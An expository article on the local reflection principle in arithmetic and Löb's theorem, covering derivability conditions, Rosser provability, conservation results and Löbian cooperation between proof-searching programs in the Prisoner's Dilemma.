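# The local reflection principle and Löb's theorem

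## What the local reflection principle says

In mathematical logic, the local reflection principle for a formal theory T is the collection of all sentences of the form "if T proves φ, then φ", where φ is a sentence in the language of T. Anyone who accepts all of them accepts, case by case, that T proves nothing false. J. Barkley Rosser and Alan Turing introduced reflection principles in the 1930s (Nogina 2014, *On a Hierarchy of Reflection Principles in Peano Arithmetic*). In 1955 Martin Löb proved that T can derive "if T proves φ, then φ" only in the trivial case where T already proves φ.

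The principle concerns proofs, but the theories in question concern numbers. Writing it down exactly therefore takes some preparation.

### Sentences and proofs as numbers

A theory is a set of axioms that a computer can list, together with the rules of first-order logic. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), whose language has symbols for zero, "the next number after", addition and multiplication. A few axioms fix how these behave. The rest come from the induction schema, which has one axiom for each formula φ(x): if φ holds of 0, and φ holds of x+1 whenever it holds of x, then φ holds of every number. There are infinitely many of these axioms, but a computer can still check whether a given sentence is an axiom of PA. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. The notation T ⊢ φ means "T proves φ". Every theory T below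 contains PA.

The variables of PA range over numbers, so its language has no direct way to refer to a sentence. Kurt Gödel solved this problem by giving every sentence a number. In the version in the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, the symbol "0" has the number 1 and "=" has the number 5. The code of a string is a product of successive primes, with the symbols' numbers as exponents, so the formula 0=0 has the code 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430. A proof, which is a list of formulas, gets a code in the same way, with the formulas' codes as exponents. (A one-line proof consisting of 0=0 would have the code 2²⁴³⁰, which has 732 digits. These numbers only have to exist; nobody computes with them.) Other schemes work just as well. Łełyk and Nicolai (2023), in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, list all strings by length, and alphabetically within each length, and use a string's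 place in the list as its code. A scheme needs only a mechanical way to get from an expression to its code and back. The notation ⌜φ⌝ stands for the code of φ.

Once proofs have codes, "y codes a T-proof of the sentence with code x" is a relation between two numbers, and a machine can check it by decoding y, verifying each line, and comparing the last line with x. Arithmetic can express every relation that a machine can check in this way, so there is a formula Prf_T(y, x) that expresses this one. T also "captures" the relation, in the terminology of *Back to Basics* (Smith 2009), which means that for any two given numbers, T proves that the relation holds if it does and proves that it fails otherwise.

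The provability predicate puts "some number" in front:

Prov_T(x) is the formula ∃y Prf_T(y, x).

Prov_T(⌜φ⌝) means that some number codes a T-proof of φ. A machine can check whether a given number codes such a proof. It can also search for one, and will find it if it exists, but otherwise the search never ends. Sentences of this form, "some number has a certain checkable property", are called Σ1 sentences, and those of the form "every number has a certain checkable property" are called Π1 sentences.

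### The derivability conditions

Löb's 1955 paper isolated three properties of Prov_T that most later work relies on. For all sentences φ and ψ:

- **D1.** If T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ Prov_T(⌜φ⌝). Whatever T proves, T also proves to be provable.
- **D2.** T ⊢ Prov_T(⌜φ → ψ⌝) → (Prov_T(⌜φ⌝) → Prov_T(⌜ψ⌝)). T proves that if an implication and its "if" part are both provable, then so is its "then" part.
- **D3.** T ⊢ Prov_T(⌜φ⌝) → Prov_T(⌜Prov_T(⌜φ⌝)⌝). T proves that if φ is provable, then it is provable that φ is provable.

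The reason for D1 is short. If T proves φ, then some particular number n codes the proof. T proves the checkable fact Prf_T(n, ⌜φ⌝), and from it that such a number exists. D2 reflects the fact that one can join a proof of φ → ψ to a proof of φ and add ψ as a last line. D3 is the argument for D1 carried out inside T. It is also a case of something more general, which Kogure and Kurahashi (2023), in *On the conservation results for local reflection principles*, list beside it: for every Σ1 sentence φ, T ⊢ φ → Prov_T(⌜φ⌝). (The numbering varies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* has D2 and D3 the other way round.)

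These conditions can fail for a predicate that picks out exactly the right sentences. Rosser devised such a predicate, which holds of φ when some number codes a proof of φ and no smaller number codes a proof of ¬φ. If T is consistent, exactly the provable sentences satisfy it. Yet T proves that 0=1 does not satisfy Rosser's predicate, whereas by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent T cannot prove that 0=1 does not satisfy Prov_T. What T proves about its own provability therefore depends on which predicate expresses it, and from here on Prov_T is always the standard one.

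### Provable, true, and provably provable

Three claims are easy to confuse in ordinary English. "T proves φ" means that φ has a proof in T. "φ is true" is a claim about the natural numbers, regardless of what any theory proves. "T proves that φ is provable", or T ⊢ Prov_T(⌜φ⌝), means that T proves a different sentence, which asserts that there is a number that codes a proof of φ in T.

If T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ Prov_T(⌜φ⌝) by D1. None of the other implications between the three claims holds in general. Truth does not imply provability, because Gödel's first incompleteness theorem gives a true sentence that PA does not prove. Provability implies truth only if T is sound, meaning that T proves only sentences true of the natural numbers. PA is sound, since its axioms are true and the rules of logic preserve truth. Often T needs only the weaker property of Σ1-soundness, which means that it proves no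 false Σ1 sentence.

A consistent theory can lack both. Let Con(PA) be the sentence ¬Prov_PA(⌜0=1⌝), which expresses that PA is consistent, and let U be PA with the extra axiom ¬Con(PA). By the second incompleteness theorem, PA does not prove Con(PA), so U is consistent. But its new axiom is a false Σ1 sentence. U proves that some number codes a PA-proof of 0=1, and since every PA-proof is also a U-proof, U ⊢ Prov_U(⌜0=1⌝). Yet U does not prove 0=1, because it is consistent.

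### The schema

With Prov_T in hand, the definition takes one line. Local reflection for T is the set

Rfn(T) = { Prov_T(⌜φ⌝) → φ : φ is a sentence }.

Each choice of φ gives one instance. For the sentence 2+2=4, the instance is "if some number codes a T-proof of 2+2=4, then 2+2=4." T proves this instance because it proves 2+2=4, and an implication follows from its "then" part. For the sentence 0=1, the instance is "if some number codes a T-proof of 0=1, then 0=1." Since T refutes 0=1, this instance amounts to the claim that no such number exists, which means that T is consistent. A consistent T does not prove this instance.

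Whether the instances are true is a separate question from whether T proves them. All of them are true exactly when T is sound, since an instance is false only if T proves φ and φ is false. The Open Logic Project's *Löb's Theorem* makes this point when it introduces the schema, and takes it as a first hint that theories will not in general prove every instance. A theory can also prove a false instance. U proves its instance for ¬Con(PA) because the "then" part is an axiom of U, but the instance is false because U proves ¬Con(PA) and PA is consistent.

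### Why the principle is a list

It would be tidier to have one sentence, "everything T proves is true". The obstacle lies in the right-hand side of the schema. In an instance, φ occurs once through its code and once as itself, or in the terms of Łełyk and Nicolai, it is both mentioned and used. A quantifier over numbers can generalise over the code. It cannot generalise over the bare φ, which is a sentence and not a number. To say the whole thing at once one would need a formula True(x) that turns a code back into a claim, so that

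T ⊢ True(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ

for every sentence φ. Then ∀x (Prov_T(x) → True(x)) would do the job.

Alfred Tarski's theorem on the undefinability of truth shows that no such formula exists if T is consistent. The proof uses the diagonal lemma: for any formula A(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence D such that T ⊢ D ↔ A(⌜D⌝). If True(x) existed, applying the lemma to its negation would give a sentence L with T ⊢ L ↔ ¬True(⌜L⌝). But T would also prove True(⌜L⌝) ↔ L, so T would prove L ↔ ¬L and be inconsistent.

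The argument does not apply to truth for restricted classes of sentences. An arithmetical formula defines truth for Σ1 sentences, so "every Σ1 sentence that T proves is true" can be written as a single sentence of arithmetic. Pudlák (2020) notes in *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* that the same is possible at each higher level of complexity, where formulas may alternate more quantifiers. No single formula defines truth for all the levels.

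The other way out is to enlarge the language. One adds a new symbol Tr(x), with axioms for how truth behaves (a negation is true when the negated sentence is not, and so on), and then asserts

∀x (Prov_T(x) → Tr(x)),

with x ranging over codes of arithmetical sentences. This is global reflection, which Łełyk (2021), in *Metamathematics of the Global Reflection Principle*, calls the most natural way to express that a theory is trustworthy. It implies every instance of local reflection. The price is that it is no longer a sentence of arithmetic, and whoever adopts it takes on a notion that T did not have. The axioms for Tr, without global reflection, prove no new arithmetical sentences, so what global reflection adds in arithmetic does not come from the truth axioms alone.

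### Three principles that resemble it

**Uniform reflection** deals with formulas that have a free variable. For each such formula φ(x), the schema RFN(T) contains

∀x (Prov_T(⌜φ(ẋ)⌝) → φ(x)).

The dot means that one substitutes the numeral for x before taking the code, so ⌜φ(ẋ)⌝ is the code of φ(0) when x is 0, of φ(1) when x is 1, and so on. Local reflection has a separate instance for each of these sentences, while uniform reflection covers them all in one sentence. If T proves that all of them are provable, uniform reflection yields ∀x φ(x). The local instances for those sentences yield φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) one at a time, and a proof, being finite, can use only finitely many of them. Uniform reflection is properly stronger than local reflection. Pudlák explains that the principle is called "local" because each statement concerns a single proposition.

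**The reflection rule** is the claim that if T ⊢ Prov_T(⌜φ⌝), then T ⊢ φ. It holds for every Σ1-sound T: Prov_T(⌜φ⌝) is a Σ1 sentence, so if T proves it, it is true, and a proof of φ exists. The rule thus gives such a theory no new theorems. It fails for U, which proves Prov_U(⌜0=1⌝) and not 0=1. The rule applies only once T has actually proved that φ is provable. An instance of the schema is an implication, and to prove it T would have to get from the mere assumption that φ is provable to φ itself. An exercise from the Open Logic Project sets four easily confused statements side by side, and asks when each of them holds:

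| Statement | When it holds |
|---|---|
| If T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ Prov_T(⌜φ⌝) | Always (D1) |
| T ⊢ φ → Prov_T(⌜φ⌝) | For every Σ1 sentence φ; if T is Σ1-sound, it fails for Con(T) |
| If T ⊢ Prov_T(⌜φ⌝), then T ⊢ φ | For every φ, if T is Σ1-sound |
| T ⊢ Prov_T(⌜φ⌝) → φ | Only when T ⊢ φ (Löb's theorem) |

**Reflection for one given proof** is the statement that if a particular number n codes a T-proof of φ, then φ. In symbols, this is Prf_T(n, ⌜φ⌝) → φ. Nogina calls this "explicit" reflection and calls the schema "implicit" reflection. T proves every statement of the explicit form, whether or not T is sound.

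1. The number n does code a T-proof of φ. Then T proves φ, and so it proves the implication.
2. The number n does not code a T-proof of φ. This is a checkable fact, so T proves ¬Prf_T(n, ⌜φ⌝). The "if" part is refuted, and again T proves the implication.

Take n = 2430 and let φ be 0=1. In the textbook's coding, 2430 is the code of a formula. It does not code a proof, because the exponents in its prime factorization (1, 5 and 1) are not codes of formulas. T proves this, so it also proves "if 2430 codes a T-proof of 0=1, then 0=1".

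Replacing "n" by "some number" turns the statement into the local instance Prov_T(⌜φ⌝) → φ. The first case still works, because if some number codes a proof of φ, then T proves φ. The second case fails. If no number codes a proof, T proves ¬Prf_T(0, ⌜φ⌝), ¬Prf_T(1, ⌜φ⌝) and so on, but the argument needs the single sentence ¬Prov_T(⌜φ⌝), which no finite computation establishes. A consistent T never proves a sentence of this kind. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so if T proved that even one sentence is unprovable, it would prove its own consistency, contradicting the second incompleteness theorem.

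The gap is narrower than it may look. T does not merely prove each statement about a given number; it also proves, as one general sentence, that all of them are provable:

T ⊢ ∀y Prov_T(⌜Prf_T(ẏ, ⌜φ⌝) → φ⌝).

The small reflection principle is the statement that, for every y, it is provable that if y codes a proof of φ, then φ. T lacks the step from this principle to "for every y, if y codes a proof of φ, then φ". That step is an application of uniform reflection, and its conclusion is equivalent to Prov_T(⌜φ⌝) → φ.

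## Löb's theorem: which instances a theory can prove

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin published a short question in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*. Gödel had proved his first incompleteness theorem with a sentence G that is equivalent to its own unprovability, T ⊢ G ↔ ¬Prov_T(⌜G⌝). Henkin asked about the opposite case, a sentence H that expresses its own provability, so that

T ⊢ H ↔ Prov_T(⌜H⌝).

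Henkin asked whether T proves H or H is independent, meaning that T neither proves nor refutes it. Gödel's equivalence shows that a consistent T cannot prove G, and so G is true. Henkin's equivalence does not seem to settle whether T proves H. H is true if T proves it and false if T does not, and both cases look coherent. Halbach and Visser (2014), in *The Henkin Sentence*, point out that Henkin did not ask whether T might refute H. They suggest that he did not because a theory that refuted H would prove that H is unprovable, and so would prove its own consistency.

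### Kreisel's answer and Henkin's objection

Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer depends on which formula expresses provability. He accepted any formula P(x) as expressing provability in T if T proves P(⌜φ⌝) exactly when T proves φ. The simplest such formulas are Henkin's, which Kreisel printed in footnotes.

- **A provable Henkin sentence.** Gödel's technique for self-reference gives a term q whose value is the code of the sentence "q = q or Prov_T(q)". Let P₁(x) be "x = q or Prov_T(x)". Then P₁(q) has the code q, so it expresses its own P₁-provability. T proves it at once, because q = q.
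- **A refutable Henkin sentence.** Take a term r whose value is the code of "r ≠ r and Prov_T(r)", and let P₂(x) be "x ≠ r and Prov_T(x)". Then P₂(r) expresses its own P₂-provability, and T refutes it at once.

Each predicate differs from Prov_T at only one sentence and still passes Kreisel's test. In a 1954 review, Henkin objected that the first predicate expresses "a is provable or is equal to q", which is a different proposition even if it holds of the same sentences. The direct way to express provability is to write that some number codes a proof, and Kreisel's methods did not settle the question for that formula.

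### The theorem and its proof

Löb answered the question for the standard predicate. An early version of Löb (1955), *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, dealt only with Henkin's sentence. The referee suggested a more general formulation, and Henkin later confirmed to Visser that he had been the referee. The general result is this:

**Löb's theorem.** If T ⊢ Prov_T(⌜φ⌝) → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

The converse is trivial. So T proves exactly those instances of local reflection whose φ it already proves.

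The proof uses the diagonal lemma to get a sentence L equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ". The rest of the proof uses the three derivability conditions and ordinary logic.

1. T ⊢ Prov_T(⌜φ⌝) → φ. This is the assumption.
2. T ⊢ L ↔ (Prov_T(⌜L⌝) → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
3. T ⊢ Prov_T(⌜L → (Prov_T(⌜L⌝) → φ)⌝), from one half of line 2 by D1.
4. T ⊢ Prov_T(⌜L⌝) → Prov_T(⌜Prov_T(⌜L⌝) → φ⌝), from line 3 by D2.
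5. T ⊢ Prov_T(⌜Prov_T(⌜L⌝) → φ⌝) → (Prov_T(⌜Prov_T(⌜L⌝)⌝) → Prov_T(⌜φ⌝)), by D2 again.
6. T ⊢ Prov_T(⌜L⌝) → Prov_T(⌜Prov_T(⌜L⌝)⌝), by D3.
7. T ⊢ Prov_T(⌜L⌝) → Prov_T(⌜φ⌝), from lines 4, 5 and 6 by logic.
8. T ⊢ Prov_T(⌜L⌝) → φ, from lines 7 and 1.
9. T ⊢ L, from line 8 and the other half of line 2.
10. T ⊢ Prov_T(⌜L⌝), from line 9 by D1.
11. T ⊢ φ, from lines 8 and 10.

The assumption enters only at line 8. Everything up to line 7 holds for any φ whatsoever.

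Löb's theorem answers Henkin's question. Half of the equivalence for H is Prov_T(⌜H⌝) → H, and T proves this, so by the theorem T proves H. The same argument applies to every sentence that satisfies the equivalence, however one constructs it. Kreisel's refutable sentence is not a counterexample, because P₂ violates D2, as Halbach and Visser note.

T can also prove a version of the theorem about itself:

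T ⊢ Prov_T(⌜Prov_T(⌜φ⌝) → φ⌝) → Prov_T(⌜φ⌝).

One proof applies Löb's theorem to the displayed implication itself, which we call ψ. Reason in T, and suppose that ψ and Prov_T(⌜φ⌝) → φ are both provable. By D3, it is provable that Prov_T(⌜φ⌝) → φ is provable. Since ψ is provable, D2 then makes Prov_T(⌜φ⌝) provable, and a second use of D2 makes φ provable. So T proves Prov_T(⌜ψ⌝) → ψ, and by Löb's theorem T proves ψ. This formalized version of Löb's theorem is the characteristic axiom of provability logic, which treats "T proves" as an operator on sentences, like "necessarily".

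### The same argument with "true"

Löb's paper also contains an informal counterpart, which the referee suggested. Let A be any sentence, and let B be the sentence "If this sentence ..." Suppose B is true. Then what B states holds, and since B is true, so is A. So if B is true, then A is true. But that is what B states, so B is true, and therefore A is true. Since A was arbitrary, every sentence is true. Philosophers call this kind of argument Curry's paradox. Löb remarked that, unlike the liar paradox ("this sentence is not true"), it does not use the word "not", so it can expose an inconsistency even in a formal system that has no symbol for negation.

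L is B with "provable" in place of "true". The informal argument works for every A because "B is true" and B are interchangeable. By D1, if T proves a sentence, then T also proves that the sentence is provable, but no derivability condition leads from "φ is provable" back to φ. The formal argument therefore gets only as far as line 7, "if L is provable, then φ *is provable*". Getting φ itself requires the instance for φ, so the theorem covers only those φ for which T proves the instance. If T proved every instance, the argument would also work for 0=1, and the paradox would become an actual contradiction in T.

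### A proof from Gödel's second theorem

A second proof, which assumes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, may make the result less mysterious. Suppose T proves the instance for φ but not φ itself. Let S be T with the extra axiom ¬φ.

1. S is consistent. If S proved a contradiction, T would prove that ¬φ leads to a contradiction, and so T would prove φ.
2. S proves ¬Prov_T(⌜φ⌝), since it has ¬φ as an axiom and the instance as a theorem.
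3. The reasoning in step 1 is elementary enough for T to carry it out. So T proves that if φ is unprovable in T, then S is consistent. With step 2, S proves Con(S).

A consistent theory that contains PA cannot prove its own consistency, so the supposition was wrong and T does prove φ.

Conversely, Löb's theorem implies Gödel's second theorem. If T proves Con(T), then it proves "if 0=1 is provable, then 0=1", so by Löb's theorem it proves 0=1. In a 1933 paper that Halbach and Visser quote, Gödel had already observed that a system containing arithmetic cannot prove its own reflection principle in general, because the instance for a false equation would imply the system's consistency. Löb showed that T cannot prove the instance for any sentence it does not prove, including the true ones.

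### Provable, refutable and independent sentences

Let T be consistent. If T proves φ, as with 2+2=4, it proves the instance, and the instance adds nothing.

If T refutes φ, as with 0=1 or 2+2=5, the instance is equivalent to "φ is unprovable". T proves that all such claims are equivalent to Con(T), because anything follows from a sentence that T refutes. T does not prove Con(T), so it proves none of these instances.

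Gödel's sentence G is an example of an independent sentence. Its instance is "if G is provable, then G". Since G is equivalent to "G is not provable", the instance is equivalent to "if G is provable, then G is not provable". This simplifies to "G is not provable", which is equivalent to G. So to prove the instance for G, T would have to prove G.

Löb's theorem is most surprising when applied to a sentence that nobody knows to be true or false. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses the Riemann hypothesis, which was then open. A mathematician who had no idea whether the hypothesis was true might still happily assert that if PA proves it, then it is true. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove this assertion only if it can prove the hypothesis itself, even though the assertion seems safe and seems to settle nothing about the zeta function.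 If PA proved the assertion and the hypothesis were false, PA would therefore also prove a falsehood.

### Rosser's predicate

Löb's theorem requires the derivability conditions and can fail without them, as Rosser's predicate shows. Under this predicate, a proof of φ counts only if no proof of ¬φ comes before it. If T is consistent, the predicate passes Kreisel's test.

T proves that 0=1 is not Rosser-provable. Some number n codes a proof of ¬(0=1), and T proves, case by case, that no number up to n codes a proof of 0=1. A proof of 0=1 with a code larger than n would not make 0=1 Rosser-provable, because the proof of its negation has a smaller code. T therefore proves "if 0=1 is Rosser-provable, then 0=1" without proving 0=1, so Löb's theorem fails for Rosser provability. The same holds for every sentence that T refutes.

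D1 holds, since every predicate that passes Kreisel's test satisfies it. The proof of Löb's theorem otherwise uses only D2 and D3, so at least one of these must fail. Which of them fails depends on how one codes and orders proofs. According to the survey in Kurahashi (2019), *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem*, some Rosser predicates satisfy D2, some satisfy D3 and some satisfy neither, but none satisfies both.

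D2 and D3 may fail for Rosser provability. For D2, suppose that φ → ψ and φ are both Rosser-provable. Joining their proofs gives a proof of ψ, but this proof is longer and may have a larger code than some proof of ¬ψ. For D3, suppose that φ is Rosser-provable. The statement that φ is Rosser-provable then has a proof, but its negation might have an earlier one. If T is consistent, neither negation has a proof. But T cannot prove its own consistency, so this argument cannot be carried out in T.

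Changing the predicate can make further instances of the reflection schema provable in T, but if T is consistent, it cannot prove all of them for any predicate that satisfies D1. Let P be such a predicate, and let R be a sentence with T ⊢ R ↔ ¬P(⌜R⌝). If T proved P(⌜R⌝) → R, it would prove P(⌜R⌝) → ¬P(⌜R⌝), and therefore both ¬P(⌜R⌝) and R. By D1 it would then also prove P(⌜R⌝), so T would be inconsistent.

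The Rosser schema therefore strengthens T, but it is less clear whether it yields Con(T), because its instance for 0=1, the obvious source of Con(T), is now trivial. Kogure and Kurahashi report that the answer depends on the Rosser predicate. Goryachev found one whose schema yields Con(T), and Kurahashi later found one whose schema does not. Goryachev also proved that the Rosser schema is equivalent over T to ordinary local reflection exactly when it yields Con(T). One direction is immediate, since ordinary local reflection yields Con(T). For the other, T proves that if T is consistent, then "provable" and "Rosser-provable" coincide, so adding Con(T) makes the two schemas equivalent.

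For Rosser predicates, Kreisel's answer to Henkin's question, "it depends", is right. T refutes both 0=1 and the claim that 0=1 is Rosser-provable, so it proves them equivalent. This makes 0=1 a refutable Henkin sentence for any Rosser predicate. *Henkin sentences and local reflection principles for Rosser provability* shows that some Rosser predicates also have independent Henkin sentences, while others have no independent ones.

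### Programs that cooperate by proof

Löb's theorem is usually read as a restriction, but it also gives a method of proof. To prove φ, it is enough to prove that φ follows from its own provability. This method is useful whenever the existence of a proof of φ would make φ true.

The best-known case comes from game theory. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In Critch's version, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player therefore scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's source code. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Bárász, Christiano and colleagues studied one such program, FairBot, which searches for a proof in PA that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates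 if it finds a proof and defects otherwise.

What happens when FairBot plays a copy of itself? Each copy cooperates only after finding a proof that the other does, so it looks as if neither search can ever succeed. Critch reports putting the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, all of whom got it wrong at first when given no hints (as had Critch). The copies cooperate. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the argument in a few lines. Let φ be "both copies cooperate". If PA proves φ, then each copy will find a proof that the other cooperates, and so each will cooperate. PA can verify this by inspecting the code, so

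PA ⊢ Prov_PA(⌜φ⌝) → φ.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves φ, and since PA is sound, both copies cooperate. PA can prove the reflection instance for φ because the programs are built to act on proofs. The zeros of the zeta function don't depend in this way on whether the Riemann hypothesis has a proof.

FairBot also cannot be exploited, because PA is sound and therefore never proves that a defector cooperates. The argument does not require identical code, so FairBots written in different programming languages cooperate with each other, as do some that search for proofs in different theories.

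FairBot as described is not a practical program, because its search through all proofs may never end. Critch considered a version that looks only at proofs of up to k characters and defects if it finds none. Löb's theorem does not apply directly to this version, so Critch proved a bounded version of the theorem. Roughly, let φ(k) be a statement about the number k. Suppose T proves, for all k, that φ(k) holds if it has a proof of at most f(k) characters, where f is a computable function that grows fast enough. Then T proves φ(k) for every k above some threshold. Two bounded FairBots therefore cooperate if k is large enough, but for very small k they find no proof and defect.

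Critch's result rested on assumptions about how efficiently the proof system can handle its own proofs. One was that the system can check a proof of length n with a proof whose length is at most proportional to n. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, removed the assumptions for one concrete system, an extension of PA with symbols for the two actions. They proved a polynomial bound of degree 16 instead of the proportional one, and this is enough for the argument. The whole argument is now a computer-checked proof in the proof assistant Lean, and about 96,000 of its 159,000 lines are used to prove that bound.

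The same mechanism can also produce defection. If a program cooperates *unless* it finds a proof that its opponent defects, two copies of it will both defect for large enough k, because a proof that they defect would make them do so. This happens even though the program sounds more generous than FairBot. Duclaux and colleagues also corrected an example in earlier work by Critch, Dennis and Russell, in which a program defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". They had said that this program cooperates with an opponent that always cooperates, but by bounded Löb it defects against everyone for large enough k. A proof that it defects would also prove the conditional, since the "if" part would be false, and the program would then defect.

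The Lean proof shows that a threshold for k exists but does not compute it, and its value is still unknown. Levine lists as open the general question of how long the shortest proof of φ can be when Prov_T(⌜φ⌝) → φ has a proof k symbols long.

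## What a theory gains when the schema is added

By Löb's theorem, T proves the instance of local reflection for a sentence only if it proves the sentence itself. Adding the whole schema to a consistent T therefore makes it stronger. The most obvious gain is Con(T), which follows from the instance for 0=1 because T refutes 0=1.

### How far consistency goes

Con(T) in turn yields the instance for every Π1 sentence. Take Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and call it π. Reason in T + Con(T):

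1. Suppose that π is provable in T but false.
2. Then some even number is a counterexample, and a calculation can confirm this. In general, ¬π is a Σ1 sentence, so if it holds, it is provable in T.
3. T then proves both π and ¬π, which contradicts Con(T).

Over T, Con(T) is equivalent to the schema restricted to Π1 sentences. *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* (Cordón–Franco, Fernández–Duque and colleagues, 2015) proves a general version of this equivalence that also covers stronger notions of provability.

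The full schema goes further. The sentence ¬Con(T) is Σ1, and its instance is

Prov_T(⌜¬Con(T)⌝) → ¬Con(T).

T + Rfn(T) proves Con(T), so by the reflection instance for ¬Con(T), it also proves that T does not prove ¬Con(T). This is equivalent to the consistency of T + Con(T). By Gödel's second theorem, T + Con(T) cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, and in that case Con(T) does not imply the reflection instance for ¬Con(T) over T.

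The same argument works for any Π1 sentence π, not just Con(T). If T + π is consistent, it does not prove the instance for ¬π, because that instance and π together imply the consistency of T + π. Therefore, no single Π1 sentence can replace the schema unless it makes T inconsistent.

### A consistent theory with a false instance

A theory can be consistent even though some instances of its reflection schema are false. An example is the theory U from earlier, which is PA with the false axiom ¬Con(PA). Since U is consistent, Con(U) and all the Π1 instances of Rfn(U) are true, but the instance for the Σ1 sentence ¬Con(PA) is false.

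Now add each principle to PA. PA + Con(U) has only true axioms. PA + Rfn(U) is inconsistent:

1. PA proves that ¬Con(PA) is provable in U, since it is an axiom of U. The instance for ¬Con(PA) then yields ¬Con(PA).
2. The instance for 0=1 yields Con(U). Since U contains PA, this implies Con(PA).

Adding the schema is therefore safe for a sound theory, whose instances are all true, but not for every consistent one. (For U itself, even adding the true sentence Con(U) produces a contradiction, since Con(U) implies Con(PA).)

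### Measuring the gain

The step from Con(T) to the consistency of T + Con(T) can be repeated. Let Con¹(T) be Con(T), and let Conⁿ⁺¹(T) say that T + Conⁿ(T) is consistent. T + Rfn(T) proves all of these sentences, because the instance for ¬Conⁿ(T), together with Conⁿ(T), gives Conⁿ⁺¹(T). Goryachev proved that T + Rfn(T) has exactly the same Π1 consequences as T with all the sentences Conⁿ(T) added, for n ≥ 1.

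The case of a single instance shows why. Suppose that T, with the help of the instance for φ, proves some sentence γ.

1. The instance holds if φ is not provable. So T proves "φ is provable or γ".
2. The instance also holds if φ does. So T proves φ → γ, and by D1 and D2 it proves that if φ is provable, then γ is provable.
3. Combining these, T proves "γ is provable or γ".
4. The instance for γ now yields γ.

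Thus if γ follows from the instance for φ, it also follows from its own instance, however complicated φ is. If γ is a Π1 sentence, Con(T) is enough to prove it. If a Π1 sentence γ follows from two instances, Con²(T) is enough. To prove this, reason in T and suppose that γ is false. Then one of the instances fails, say the one for φ₁, so φ₁ is provable but false. Because φ₁ is provable, its instance is provable too. ¬γ is also provable, because it is a true Σ1 sentence. T therefore proves that the other instance fails, and repeating the single-instance argument inside T gives a T-proof of ¬Con(T), contrary to Con²(T). In the same way, Conⁿ(T) proves every Π1 sentence that follows from n instances.

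More complex sentences are classified by their quantifiers. A Σn sentence has n alternating blocks of quantifiers, starting with "there is", followed by a checkable property. For example, a Σ2 sentence has the form "there is an x such that for every y...". Πn sentences are defined the same way but start with "for every". Let Γ be one of the classes Σ1, Σ2, Σ3, ... or Π2, Π3, .... Lev Beklemishev proved that if T + Rfn(T) proves a sentence in Γ, then T together with only the instances of Rfn(T) for sentences in Γ already proves it. For example, any Σ1 sentence provable in T + Rfn(T) can be proved using reflection only for Σ1 sentences.

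The theorem excludes the class Π1 because it fails there. The schema's instances for Π1 sentences are together equivalent to Con(T), while the full schema also proves the Π1 sentence Con²(T).

Beklemishev's proof used provability logic. In 2023 Kogure and Kurahashi found a direct proof, which extends the single-instance argument above to any finite number of instances. It applies reflection to disjunctions such as "φ is provable or γ". If γ is in Γ, these disjunctions are also in Γ for all the classes in the theorem, but if γ is Π1 they are generally not Π1. The only derivability condition the proof uses beyond D1 is D2, so the theorem also holds for nonstandard provability predicates that satisfy D2 and are not too complex for Γ. For Rosser predicates it sometimes holds and sometimes fails.

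### Finite parts of Peano arithmetic

PA does not prove its own consistency, but it proves reflection for each finite set of its axioms, a result that goes back to Andrzej Mostowski. One case is Robinson arithmetic, a very weak theory with no induction. Even Heyting arithmetic, which is PA without the law of excluded middle, proves uniform reflection for it (Frittaion 2024, *Iterating Reflection over Intuitionistic Arithmetic*).

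For larger parts of PA, let IΣn be the theory that has induction only for Σn formulas. Any finite set of PA's axioms is contained in IΣn for some n. The proof of reflection for IΣn uses transfinite induction, which extends induction from the natural numbers to longer well-orders. A well-order is an ordering with no infinite descending sequence, and its length is measured by an ordinal. The natural numbers have length ω, and adding one element on top gives length ω+1. Gerhard Gentzen showed that PA proves transfinite induction up to each ordinal below ε₀, the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. *Slow Reflection* (Freund, 2016) gives a proof that induction up to suitable ordinals below ε₀ implies reflection for IΣn. Larger values of n require longer inductions, but for each fixed n PA can prove the induction needed.

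It follows that no finite set of axioms is enough to generate PA. If one were, PA would prove its own consistency.

PA proves reflection for each of the fragments IΣ1, IΣ2 and so on, but not for itself, even though every proof in PA uses only finitely many axioms. Given a particular proof, one can see which axioms it uses and choose n so that IΣn proves them, but an instance of the schema assumes only that some proof exists, which puts no bound on n. PA's proofs of reflection for the fragments get longer as n grows, and no single proof covers every n. Adding the schema to PA supplies reflection for all the axioms at once.

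Much of PA's own strength comes from reflection in the same way. Primitive recursive arithmetic is a weak theory that many logicians take to capture David Hilbert's "finitist" reasoning. Cordón–Franco and colleagues recount that Kreisel and Azriel Lévy proved in 1968 that adding uniform reflection to this theory yields exactly PA, including the full induction schema.

### What uniform reflection adds: Goodstein's theorem

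Every theorem of T + Rfn(T) follows from T together with true Π1 sentences, which limits what local reflection can prove. If T proves φ, then T proves the instance Prov_T(⌜φ⌝) → φ. If T does not prove φ, then ¬Prov_T(⌜φ⌝) is a true Π1 sentence that implies the instance. Kolmakov (2019), in *Local reflection, definable elements and 1-provability*, calls this result Feferman's theorem, after Solomon Feferman.

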